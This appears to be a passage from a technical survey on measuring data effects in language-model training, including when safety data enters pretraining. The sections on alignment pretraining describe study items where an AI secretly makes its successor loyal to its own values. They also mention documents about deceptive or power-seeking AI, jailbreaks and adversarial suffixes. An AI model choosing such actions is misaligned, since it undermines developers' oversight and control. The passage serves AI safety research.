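A correlation of 0.75 halves the standard error, from 2.3 points to about 1.2. The pronoun experiment has a form of pairing, since each edited model shares the first 79% or 93% of its training with its comparison model.

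Pairing has a drawback when there are few runs. Three pairs at each of two sizes give six differences from which to estimate the noise, whereas an unpaired analysis uses all twelve scores. An effect therefore has to be larger, relative to its standard error, to be significant in the paired test. With three runs per cell, pairing helps only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.3.

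### One passage in 2.5 billion tokens

The cleanest control so far comes from *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026), which studied what a single training example does to a model. Speck and Shepard trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124M parameters from scratch, using eight seeds and four conditions. At each seed, the four models were bit-identical through step 199, which matching fingerprints of the weights confirmed on two machines. Training stayed deterministic after that, so only the content of one row could make the four models differ.

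At step 200 of 9,536, three of the four models had one row of a 256-row batch replaced. The new row contained a 194-token passage surrounded by fixed text. One model's passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles in 1964; another's was a made-up story about a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington; and the third's was random characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept the original row.

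Speck and Shepard isolated the effect of a passage by comparing the model trained on it with the model trained on the other story. Fifty steps after the change, the model trained on the passage had a lower average loss on it, by 0.039 nats for the Harrington story and 0.044 for the Nicol story. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a difference of 0.04 means about 4% more probability per token. The effect appeared at all eight seeds. By the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, and neither was statistically significant.

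A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too noisy to detect it. The minimum detectable effect helps to distinguish these cases. It is the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect with a given probability, usually 80%, at a given significance level, usually 5%. With eight pairs, it is about 3.3 times the standard error.

For the Harrington story, the minimum detectable effect at the end of training was 0.025 nats. An effect that had stayed at 0.039 nats would very probably have shown up, so the null result is good evidence that most of the effect had faded. For the Nicol story, the minimum was 0.079 nats, almost twice the effect measured at fifty steps. Even if that effect had not faded at all, the experiment would have missed it more often than not, so the null result for Nicol is not good evidence of forgetting.

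With a standard deviation of 2 points and three unpaired runs per cell, the minimum detectable interaction is about 7.4 points, which is larger than the 6-point interaction in the invented stereotype example. A finding of "no significant interaction" from such an experiment would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the data effect depends on model size.

Speck and Shepard also found that pairing by seed barely helped for their preregistered outcome, the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the weights of two models. When they compared the barriers of the two stories, each measured against the twin, pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference only from 0.0286 to 0.0277, which implies a correlation of about 0.07. They conclude that, for this outcome, compute would be better used on another pair of passages than on another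 seed.

Replacing one row moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the seed did, and random characters moved them about as far as the two stories did. But a changed model and its twin had barely different losses on unseen text, and the barrier between them was only 3% of the barrier between models trained with different seeds. So the distance between weights is a poor measure of what a model learned from an edit.

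The twin was also a misleading control for measuring the effect of the passage itself. At the end of training, one group of models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage that was not in their training data. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift shared by all the models with a replaced row. To isolate the effect of an edit's content, a researcher may therefore need another control that receives an equally large edit with different content.

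The study covers one small model, one pair of stories and one moment in training. Speck and Shepard added the passage measurements after seeing other results. The study doesn't show that larger models forget a passage as quickly, or that a fact repeated in thousands of documents fades.

### Estimating influence without a rerun

Measuring the effect of one passage took 32 training runs of nearly ten hours each. Doing this for every document in a training set is impossible, so researchers estimate the effects instead. The best-known estimate is the influence function,

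$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

where $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test example, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Reading from the right, $\nabla L(z)$ is how the example pushes on the weights, $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a shift of the trained weights, and $\nabla L(z')$ converts the shift into a change in the loss on the test example. A positive value means that removing $z$ would raise that loss, so $z$ helped.

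For a 124M-parameter model, the Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models.

A known data order makes another estimate possible. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used Pythia's public batches to estimate how well each model remembers the text it trained on. They borrowed difference-in-differences from economics, a method that compares a treated group with an untreated one before and after the treatment. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that the checkpoint at step $c$ gives to text from batch $g$, and let $\infty$ stand for text that the model never trained on. The estimate is

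$$\big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

The first bracket is the model's improvement on the batch since just before training on it, and the second is its improvement on unseen text over the same steps. The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both if it had not trained on the batch. It needs only scores from the saved checkpoints, with no retraining.

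Larger Pythia models memorized their training batches more strongly and for longer, while the 70M model showed no lasting memorization. The effect of exposure to a text, estimated from existing models, therefore depended on model size. The 12B model's memorization pattern over training could also be predicted from the 410M model, but less well from the 70M and 160M models.

Difference-in-differences estimates only how much better a model predicts the text it trained on. It can't measure how a batch changed gender bias, because bias is a property of the whole model and there is no untreated part to compare with. It also subtracts any benefit that spreads to unseen text. In the OLMo 2 midtraining experiment by Banaei and colleagues, unseen arXiv papers gained about two thirds as much as inserted ones, so a difference-in-differences estimate would count only the remaining third of the gain.

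### Checking the estimates against reruns

A fair check of an estimated data effect needs a rerun that changes the training data in the same way the estimate assumes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using a small image classifier for which they could compute the effects accurately. Removing an example and slightly increasing its weight ranked the training examples differently, even without approximation error. By the same logic, an estimate of the effect of leaving a document out of all of training may disagree with a rerun of only the last 7%, even if both are right.

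In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining small GPT-2 models without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned a particular fact. They measured what share of the ten most influential sentences for a test item came from the removed set. With the largest training set, the best approximation reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". A plain keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the best shares were 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other.

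Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, most of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. These may have helped, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

Chance also complicates this test. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without the supporting sentences lost 261 facts that the full model knew. Its accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, so it must have gained roughly 158 that the full model lacked. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, without "Warsaw" in the data, the model more easily answers "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained one model per condition, with the data in a different order each time, and the PolyPythias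 results suggest that many answers would change even if no sentences were removed. A second model trained on the full data would show how many of the 261 lost facts depended on the removed sentences.

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a newer method that doesn't assume training reached a minimum. It differentiates the final loss back through every training step, which gives the exact rate at which the loss would change if an example counted slightly less. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models of 86M and 152M parameters that learned arithmetic, by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in the 152M model, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in loss was 0.86 to 0.99.

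The method failed over a full run of about 30,500 steps in the 86M model. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Lee and colleagues got finite scores by limiting the growth, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2.

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that influence should therefore be defined over the whole range of models that training could produce. An example can then matter because it makes the results more or less variable, even if the average stays the same. A developer who filters out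 harmful text would want to know the effect on both the average and the variability, since a filter that works on average could still leave harmful behavior in an occasional run.

Whole categories of data gave more repeatable results than single blocks. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152M model with one type of arithmetic text removed at a time, using three seeds for each, and tested it on 200 unseen problems. It solved 148 on average when they removed random text, 126 without simple arithmetic facts and none without worked examples. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so part of that drop may come from losing the format rather than the arithmetic.

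## Whether the data change early or late in training

Rerunning Pythia-6.9B from a fifth of the way through training would take about 26,700 GPU-hours, compared with 2,300 for the last 7%. Most experiments on open training runs therefore change the data late, when the model has already learned most of what it will know and little or no training follows that could overwrite the change.

Nadkarni and colleagues changed text in the first 0.4% of OLMo 2's pretraining, but they tested the models as soon as the edited stretch ended. Neither they nor the Pythia team measured how much of an effect remains after hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, or after post-training, and a developer deciding what to put into a dataset needs to know both.

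Two studies from 2026 inserted safety-related text at different points in pretraining and tested the models before and after post-training. Their results appear to conflict on the best time to insert the text.

### Text about AI systems in a 6.9B model

Web text contains much discussion of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such text learns to expect AI assistants to behave that way. They compared 6.9B-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying the text about AI systems. The unedited baseline reuses the pretraining checkpoint of the Deep Ignorance baseline.

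The filtered model trained without the documents that a blocklist flagged for discussing AI, about 9% of the total. Two other models trained on all the original text plus about 1% more in synthetic documents, which other language models wrote as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations choose a harmful action, and in the other's they consider the harmful action and reject it.

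The test has 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned with what the developers want and one misaligned. In one example, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. Opus wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question.

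| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the unedited model's 45% is only a weak preference for the aligned action. The documents about misaligned AI raised the score above 50% on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. The documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect on both sets of questions.

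The article results need some caution because the synthetic documents were based on the article questions. For every article question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action. They generated none for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on those questions shows that the effect extends to questions the documents did not target. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and their topics overlap.

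How closely the added data resemble the test probably matters a good deal. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because the dilemma documents are closer to the test questions, or because so many of the tokens in fiction are plot and scenery.

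The filter was imprecise. Its most frequent triggers included ordinary technical terms such as "transformers" and "neural networks", and Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed. The filtered model was therefore trained on less text about machine learning in general and on some other documents more than once. Any of these changes could have contributed to its lower score.

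### Throughout, in midtraining or in the last billion tokens

To test timing, Tice and colleagues resumed training from the unedited model and inserted the synthetic documents late. The midtraining versions have about 500 million synthetic tokens spread through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The final-stage versions finish midtraining on unedited text and then train on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. This final stage lasts fewer than 240 steps.

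A full run, including post-training, takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at the $1.75 per hour that Tice and colleagues assume. The extra billion tokens take around 36 of those GPU-hours, or about $60, if compute is divided in proportion to tokens.

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The next table shows misaligned choices on the article questions. The post-trained models answered without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

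| Documents added | Where | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5B | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5B | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI | Final billion tokens | 0.5B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5B | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5B | 67.2% | 44.6% |
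| Misaligned AI | Final billion tokens | 0.5B | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Among the base models, inserting synthetic text later had the larger effect in both directions, even though the late versions contain a tenth as much of it. The clearest comparison is between the two final-stage models, which started from the same checkpoint, trained on the same amount of new text, and ended up almost 73 points apart. Comparisons of either one with the unedited model are less well controlled, because the unedited model did not train on an extra billion tokens of ordinary text.

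The learning rate helps explain why so few steps had such a large effect. It had fallen to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues raised it to 0.000225 at the start of each late stage, three quarters of its pretraining peak, whereas Pythia's late edits ran at roughly a tenth to a fifth of the peak. A late edit can change a model much more when the learning rate is restarted than when the original schedule continues, so results from the two kinds of edit are hard to compare.

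Post-training removed most of the advantage of inserting the aligned documents late. The final-stage model's rate rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, and the midtraining model's from 6.0% to 24.2%, while the model that had seen the documents throughout rose only from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute these rises to the post-training data, whose safety examples mostly cover toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

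The difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to conclude that either time is better. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they reflect only variation in the wording of the prompt. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two rates are 9.3% and 9.4%. On the textbook questions without a system prompt, the rates are 9.6% and 12.6%.

Midtraining-only insertion did worse than both insertion throughout and final-stage insertion. Without a system prompt, it achieved about half the reduction that insertion throughout did, and with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, about four fifths. The final-stage model had the same number of synthetic tokens as the midtraining-only model, but they made up half of its last billion tokens, compared with 1% of midtraining. The final-stage documents were both more concentrated and later, so the experiment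 can't separate the two effects.

Adding misaligned documents throughout training left the post-trained model 8 points less misaligned than the unedited one, while adding them only late left it 10 to 11 points more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to suppress. They also saw misalignment in the model trained on these documents throughout fall sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. They found no error in their setup that would explain the fall.

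If the reversal is real, changing the data only at the end of a run can seriously mislead developers. A developer who tested these documents in a late rerun would conclude that they make the assistant worse and would filter them out of the whole dataset. Judging by the models that saw the documents throughout training, this would make the assistant slightly worse.

But chance could also have affected this result more than the others. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, at one size. The models with documents throughout are separate training runs with a reshuffled data order, while the late versions share the baseline's pretraining checkpoint, so the early and late conditions also differ in data order. Tice and colleagues mention the reshuffling as a possible reason for uneven results on ordinary benchmarks. For example, the model with aligned documents throughout scored 74%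 on a set of easy science questions, while the unedited model scored 85%.

They defend using a single seed by citing research that found training stable across seeds, including the ten-seed Pythia study. But that study's gender bias scores varied widely between seeds, and those scores are closer to what this experiment measures.

The two-choice questions are another limit. GPT-5.2 picks the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time under normal instructions and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the misaligned option is easy to recognize. A low misalignment score therefore shows that a model favors the answer an AI system is supposed to give, but not how the model would act over a long task with tools. Tice and colleagues say such tasks are beyond their 6.9B models.

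After post-training, another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions left the misalignment rates about the same. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice, such as bad medical answers, made all four main models broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data.

### Safety data that starts after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data entered training. They trained 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They started every model on text that had passed a safety filter, and added safety data to the mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

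The safety data came from harmful web pages. Another model rewrote some of them to keep the facts while explaining the dangers, and turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one of two sets of experiments, harmful passages also contained a special marker token at random positions, so the models learned to associate it with harmful text.

The marker allows a safer way of generating answers, called SafeBeam. The model writes ten candidate answers in parallel, and the program repeatedly drops the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by the marker. Sam and colleagues compared SafeBeam with ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most probable.

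Sam and colleagues mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. They tested the base models, the same models after instruction tuning (post-training on example conversations), and the instruction-tuned models after one pass of fine-tuning on grade-school math. The math data contain nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. They plot the rates without tabulating them, so the results are best read as a ranking rather than as exact values.

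| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After math fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Attacked with optimized suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The last row refers to a stronger attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Among the base models under ordinary sampling, the one trained without any safety data was the least safe, even though all its training data had passed the filter.

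The best point in training to introduce safety data depends on how the model generates its answers. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that SafeBeam needs a strong link between the marker and harmful content, and that training on both from the beginning gives the link more time to form. Consistent with this, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations separated safe from harmful text best when the marker had been present from the start. For ordinary sampling, they hypothesize that safety data may work better once the model has a stable grasp of language.

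The shaded ranges in the plots come from five rounds of sampling answers, so they show little about how much a second training run would differ. Starting 20% or 60% of the way through training may well be equally good. Each extra run would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, since training one model uses 32 GPUs for six to seven days.

### Why the starting point can't be separated from the amount

In this experiment, models that start on safety data earlier also train on more of it. If the data arrive at a constant rate once they start, the model that starts 20% of the way through training gets 80% as much as the model that had them from the beginning, the 60% model gets 40% as much, and the last model gets none.

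Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but amount could still be all that matters, because a moderate amount could be better than a large one. Each starting point in the experiment has its own amount, so any curve plotted against the starting point can also be plotted against the amount.

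The effect of timing is easily confused with the effect of amount in the models' capability scores. The model trained with safety data from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 10.0% for the model that received it from 20% of the way through training, 5.8% for the one that received it from 60%, and 6.0% for the one that received none. The higher scores could be an effect of learning early, or the rewritten pages may simply contain useful facts, and the early models read more of those pages.

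Most work on safety data in pretraining can't show whether the data had to be there from the start. In *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety verdicts throughout the pretraining text of a 1.7B model and used matching post-training. The model resisted attacks better than one with standard pretraining and post-training. This shows that the combination works, but the study had no model trained on the verdicts only late in pretraining, so it can't show whether they were needed earlier.

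Tice and colleagues' comparison has a different form of this problem. Their late models had a tenth of the synthetic tokens, which makes the late results more impressive but means the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

Separating the effect of timing from the effect of amount requires moving the same data to different points in training without adding or removing any. Suppose a run has 600 billion tokens, 6 billion of them from safety documents. One model would see those documents in the first fifth of training, another in the middle fifth and a third in the last fifth. The ordinary documents they displace would move to the places the safety documents had left. All three models would then read the same documents, with the same concentration of safety text in the fifth that contains it, and would differ only in the order. Repeating this with 3 billion and 12 billion safety tokens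 would give the effect of the amount at each position.

Even this design mixes several effects of timing. The model that sees safety text early has gone longest without it when training ends, and the learning rate is different at each position. A researcher could test the effect of the learning rate separately by running the last fifth of training twice, once on the original schedule and once with the learning rate restarted.

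### The same reflections from the start or only at the end

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a list of values for an AI assistant (a "constitution") and had a language model write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents in light of those values. The reflections average 53 tokens, appear in about 10% of the documents and make up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

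One model trained on the reflections in place throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections only in the final stage, when the learning rate falls to zero. Both models trained to predict the same tokens. A third trained on the reflections at both times, and a fourth never did. The four models vary early and late exposure independently, and all received the same post-training.

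The results depended on the behavior. Late exposure was enough for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), since the models that saw the reflections at the end did at least as well as the one that saw them only in place throughout pretraining.

Reflections improved the model's choices in moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted, but only if the model saw them from the start of training. In the larger of two experiments, seeing them from the start lowered the rate of risky choices by 18 points compared with no reflections and by 19 compared with late reflections, so the late reflections had no measurable effect on this test. On the harder questions about the constitution, the model scored 14 points higher when it saw reflections from the start than when it saw them late.

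The amount of data doesn't explain the advantage of an early start, but what the models learned to predict might. The model that saw reflections throughout training learned to predict each document and its reflection together. The late model had already trained on the documents, and in the closing stage it learned to predict only the reflections. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections throughout pretraining but stopped the model from learning the text of the harmful documents around them. That model's score on the constitution questions fell close to that of a model with no reflections, so part of the early advantage may come from learning the document and the reflection together. The late model also trained for about 47,000 more steps, because the closing stage did not pack its documents tightly.

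Risky choices fell only when the post-training conversations had the same style of reflection as the pretraining text. When the conversations kept the standard answers from the original datasets, the values from pretraining mostly did not show.

### How far the results agree

The experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Sam and colleagues never tested a brief insertion of safety data at the end of training. The latest they started adding it was 60% of the way through, which left 240 billion tokens of training with safety data. Tice and colleagues never tested a long insertion that starts partway through. In their 6.9B experiment, the late insertion that started earliest covered 50 billion tokens.

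They also measured different things. Refusing harmful requests is close to the behavior that Minder and colleagues found late exposure can teach, and Sam and colleagues found that delaying the safety data did not weaken it under ordinary sampling. Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action is closer to the moral dilemmas. On that choice, the midtraining-only model of Tice and colleagues ended up 11 points worse after post-training than the model that saw the documents throughout, the same direction Minder and colleagues found.

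The exception is the final-stage model, which did about as well as the model that had the data inserted throughout training. Its synthetic text was extremely concentrated and covered dilemmas very similar to the test questions. A reasonable interpretation is that late, concentrated exposure can teach behavior that the documents describe directly, while behavior in unfamiliar situations benefits more from long exposure. The results on the textbook questions fit this only partly, since the final-stage model did almost as well on those.

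The effects of late insertion can also be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110B parameters, on an added 190 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI dispatchers that follow a fairness charter when assigning ships to trade routes. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed.

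When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so ordinary chat tests would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues started from finished base models and trained none on text about the charter from the beginning, so their experiment doesn't show whether an early start would have made the behavior harder to undo.

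### What is missing is a comparison across sizes

Tice and colleagues used 6.9B models, and Sam and colleagues used 1.7B models. Comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the safety data, the tests and the insertion points also differ. Neither study can show whether a larger model responds more to an early edit, or whether the effects of late edits on a small model predict anything about a large one.

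Minder and colleagues report results for two model sizes. The advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 4 points in a 1.7B model to 19 in a 3B model on the moral dilemmas, and from 7 to 14 on the harder constitution questions. But the smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and the larger on 500 billion, or about 59 and 167 tokens per parameter, and their architectures also differ. The growth could come from size, longer training or both. Minder and colleagues accurately describe it as growth with the training budget.

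The larger increase, an interaction of 15 points, is probably more than noise in the test, because the set has at least 586 questions and the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about 4 points. With only 217 constitution questions, the 7-point increase on them is about one standard error. Neither standard error includes differences between seeds, since each model was trained once.

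Baines and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found that midtraining had no effect on a 4B model at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens. It did affect larger models, including on charter rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Adherence to those rules rose from 26% to 37% in a 27B model and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The 4B and 27B models belong to Google's Gemma 3 family but GLM-4.5-Air does not, so comparing it with the 27B model changes the original training data as well as the size.

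The effect of timing may depend on model size. Larger Pythia models retain a batch of text for longer, so the effect of an early data change might disappear in a small model but persist in a large one. A late change would show up in both, so a researcher who tested only late changes would miss this difference.

A researcher could use Pythia's standard models to test whether the timing of a data change matters. They could change the same 10,000 steps of text in each model, beginning at step 10,000, 70,000 or 133,000, and train each one to the end. With a control rerun from each starting point, the 70M, 410M and 1.4B models would together take about 30,700 GPU-hours for one run per condition, or roughly $54,000 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. Nearly two thirds of that would be for the runs that begin at step 10,000. The two smaller models would take only about 9,200 GPU-hours, so they are the sensible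 ones to rerun with several seeds.

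## Training many data recipes at many sizes

A rerun from a checkpoint can't change what the model learned before that point, so researchers have to train new models from scratch to change the data from the first step. A data recipe is one way of choosing, filtering and mixing sources into a training set. Training a model for every combination of several recipes and several model sizes produces a recipe-by-size grid. Any two recipes at any two sizes in the grid provide the four scores needed to calculate an interaction, the amount by which a data effect differs between sizes.

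Pythia is the smallest example, with eight sizes but only two recipes, the full Pile and a deduplicated copy. Its LAMBADA scores showed no detectable interaction between recipe and size. One pair of similar recipes can't show how often the better recipe for a small model is also better for a large one, so researchers need a grid with many recipes.

### DataDecide's 1,050 models

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. Some recipes are well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are variations on one collection, according to the dataset's card on Hugging Face, such as Dolma (Ai2's mixture of web pages, code, papers and forum posts) without its Reddit posts or without its code, or a web crawl reduced to the 10% or 20% of documents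 that a quality classifier rated highest. Three more recipes mix Dolma with 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered web collection.

Each model trains on about 100 tokens per parameter, from 0.4 billion tokens at 4M parameters to 100 billion at 1B, so the measured effect of size includes the effect of longer training. A fixed rule sets the batch size and learning rate for each model size, so all 25 recipes at one size share the same settings. The peak learning rate falls from 0.014 at 4M parameters to 0.0021 at 1B.

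Magnusson and colleagues guarantee three complete runs per recipe only at 1B. At the other sizes, the runs with the second and third seeds stop once they have used 25% of the compute of a 1B run. The paper estimates compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that estimate, the limit cuts short only the extra 750M runs, which stop about 58% of the way through training. The whole suite took about 820,000 GPU-hours on H100s.

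### Decision accuracy

A developer with several candidate datasets would like to train a small model on each and use the winner for the large model. Decision accuracy measures how often this works. Let $y_A$ be the score of recipe $A$ at the target size (1B), averaged over three seeds, and let $\hat y_A$ be the score that the small models predict or simply achieve. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs of recipes, decision accuracy is

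$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(A,B) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A - \hat y_B) = \operatorname{sign}(y_A - y_B)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they don't. Guessing would give 50%. Here is an invented example with three recipes.

| Recipe | Score at 150M | Score at 1B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 56% |
| B | 44% | 55% |
| C | 48% | 62% |

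The small models correctly rank C above A and B, but wrongly rank B above A. Two of the three pairs are right, so decision accuracy is 67%.

In the real grid, the ranking at 150M correctly predicts which of two recipes will do better at 1B for about 80% of pairs, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so the 150M ranking is wrong for about 60 of them. A 150M run uses about 2% of the compute of a 1B run, so ranking all 25 recipes at 150M takes about half the compute of training one 1B model.

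Magnusson and colleagues also tried to predict the winners by fitting scaling laws, formulas that describe how performance improves with compute. Their basic version has two steps,

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

The first formula predicts the loss $L$ from the compute $C$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The second converts the loss into accuracy along an S-shaped curve. The curves were fitted separately for each recipe, using at least three model sizes, and extended to 1B parameters.

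None of eight variants of this method made better decisions than ranking models of one size with the same compute. In principle the method should do better, because if recipe A starts behind B but improves faster, the curves can show that A will overtake, which a ranking at one size can't. But the best variant's predicted accuracy was off by 2.6 points on average, even when the fit included every size below 1B. An error that large can easily reverse the order of two recipes a point apart.

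### When two recipes swap places

Decision accuracy counts only the interactions that change the winner. In the invented table, C's lead over B grows from 4 points to 7, but this 3-point interaction doesn't count because C still wins. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, found the same pattern across eight datasets and four model sizes from 130M to 1.7B. The best datasets kept the same ranking at every size, while the gaps between them widened as model size increased. Every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so longer training can't explain the widening. Part of it may only reflect small models scoring near the guessing rate.

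Recipes A and B swap places, with an interaction of 4 points. A real reversal is the strongest evidence of an interaction, but two recipes can also swap because of chance differences between runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between seeds at 1B reaches 2 points for some recipes on most tests. With that much variation and three runs per cell, the interaction has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the swap could well be noise. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, the standard error would be 0.6 and the swap would almost certainly be real.

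Chance alone can produce many swaps. Suppose one recipe is truly better by 1 point at both sizes, so there is no interaction, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing one small run per recipe with the average of three large runs per recipe will then show a swap about 30% of the time. An error rate of 20% in the real grid is therefore compatible with few true interactions, though it doesn't rule out many. Magnusson and colleagues think the high accuracy of the simple ranking implies relatively few crossovers, but they also see the recipes' trends cross often and find it hard to tell true crossovers from noise.

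The repeated seeds allow a simple check of whether the better of two recipes changes with model size. A pair passes if all three runs of one recipe beat all three runs of the other at 150M and the reverse holds at 1B. If the two recipes didn't differ at all, this would happen once in 200 tries. Among 300 pairs, one or two would pass by chance, so ten or twenty passes would be good evidence that some recipes suit one size better than another. The check misses smaller interactions, because the two sets of three runs usually overlap unless the gap is large.

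Noise also varies between tests. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), decision accuracy was higher on tests where the recipes' scores were far apart relative to the noise in each run (a correlation of 0.79). Heineman and colleagues also trained twenty extra 1B models, changing only the starting weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. The tests on which these models' scores differed most were also those on which a single model's score changed most between its last few checkpoints. A researcher with only one run can therefore get an idea of which tests are noisy, although changes between checkpoints do not directly measure variation between seeds.

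Some recipes seem to swap ranks between model sizes only because of how researchers score the test. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy on the code tests HumanEval and MBPP predicted the 1B ranking no better than chance. When Magnusson and colleagues instead scored the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, about 80% of the predictions were right. The recipes already differed at the small sizes, but accuracy was too coarse to show it. At sizes close to 1B, accuracy was the better predictor.

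### The settings can favor a recipe

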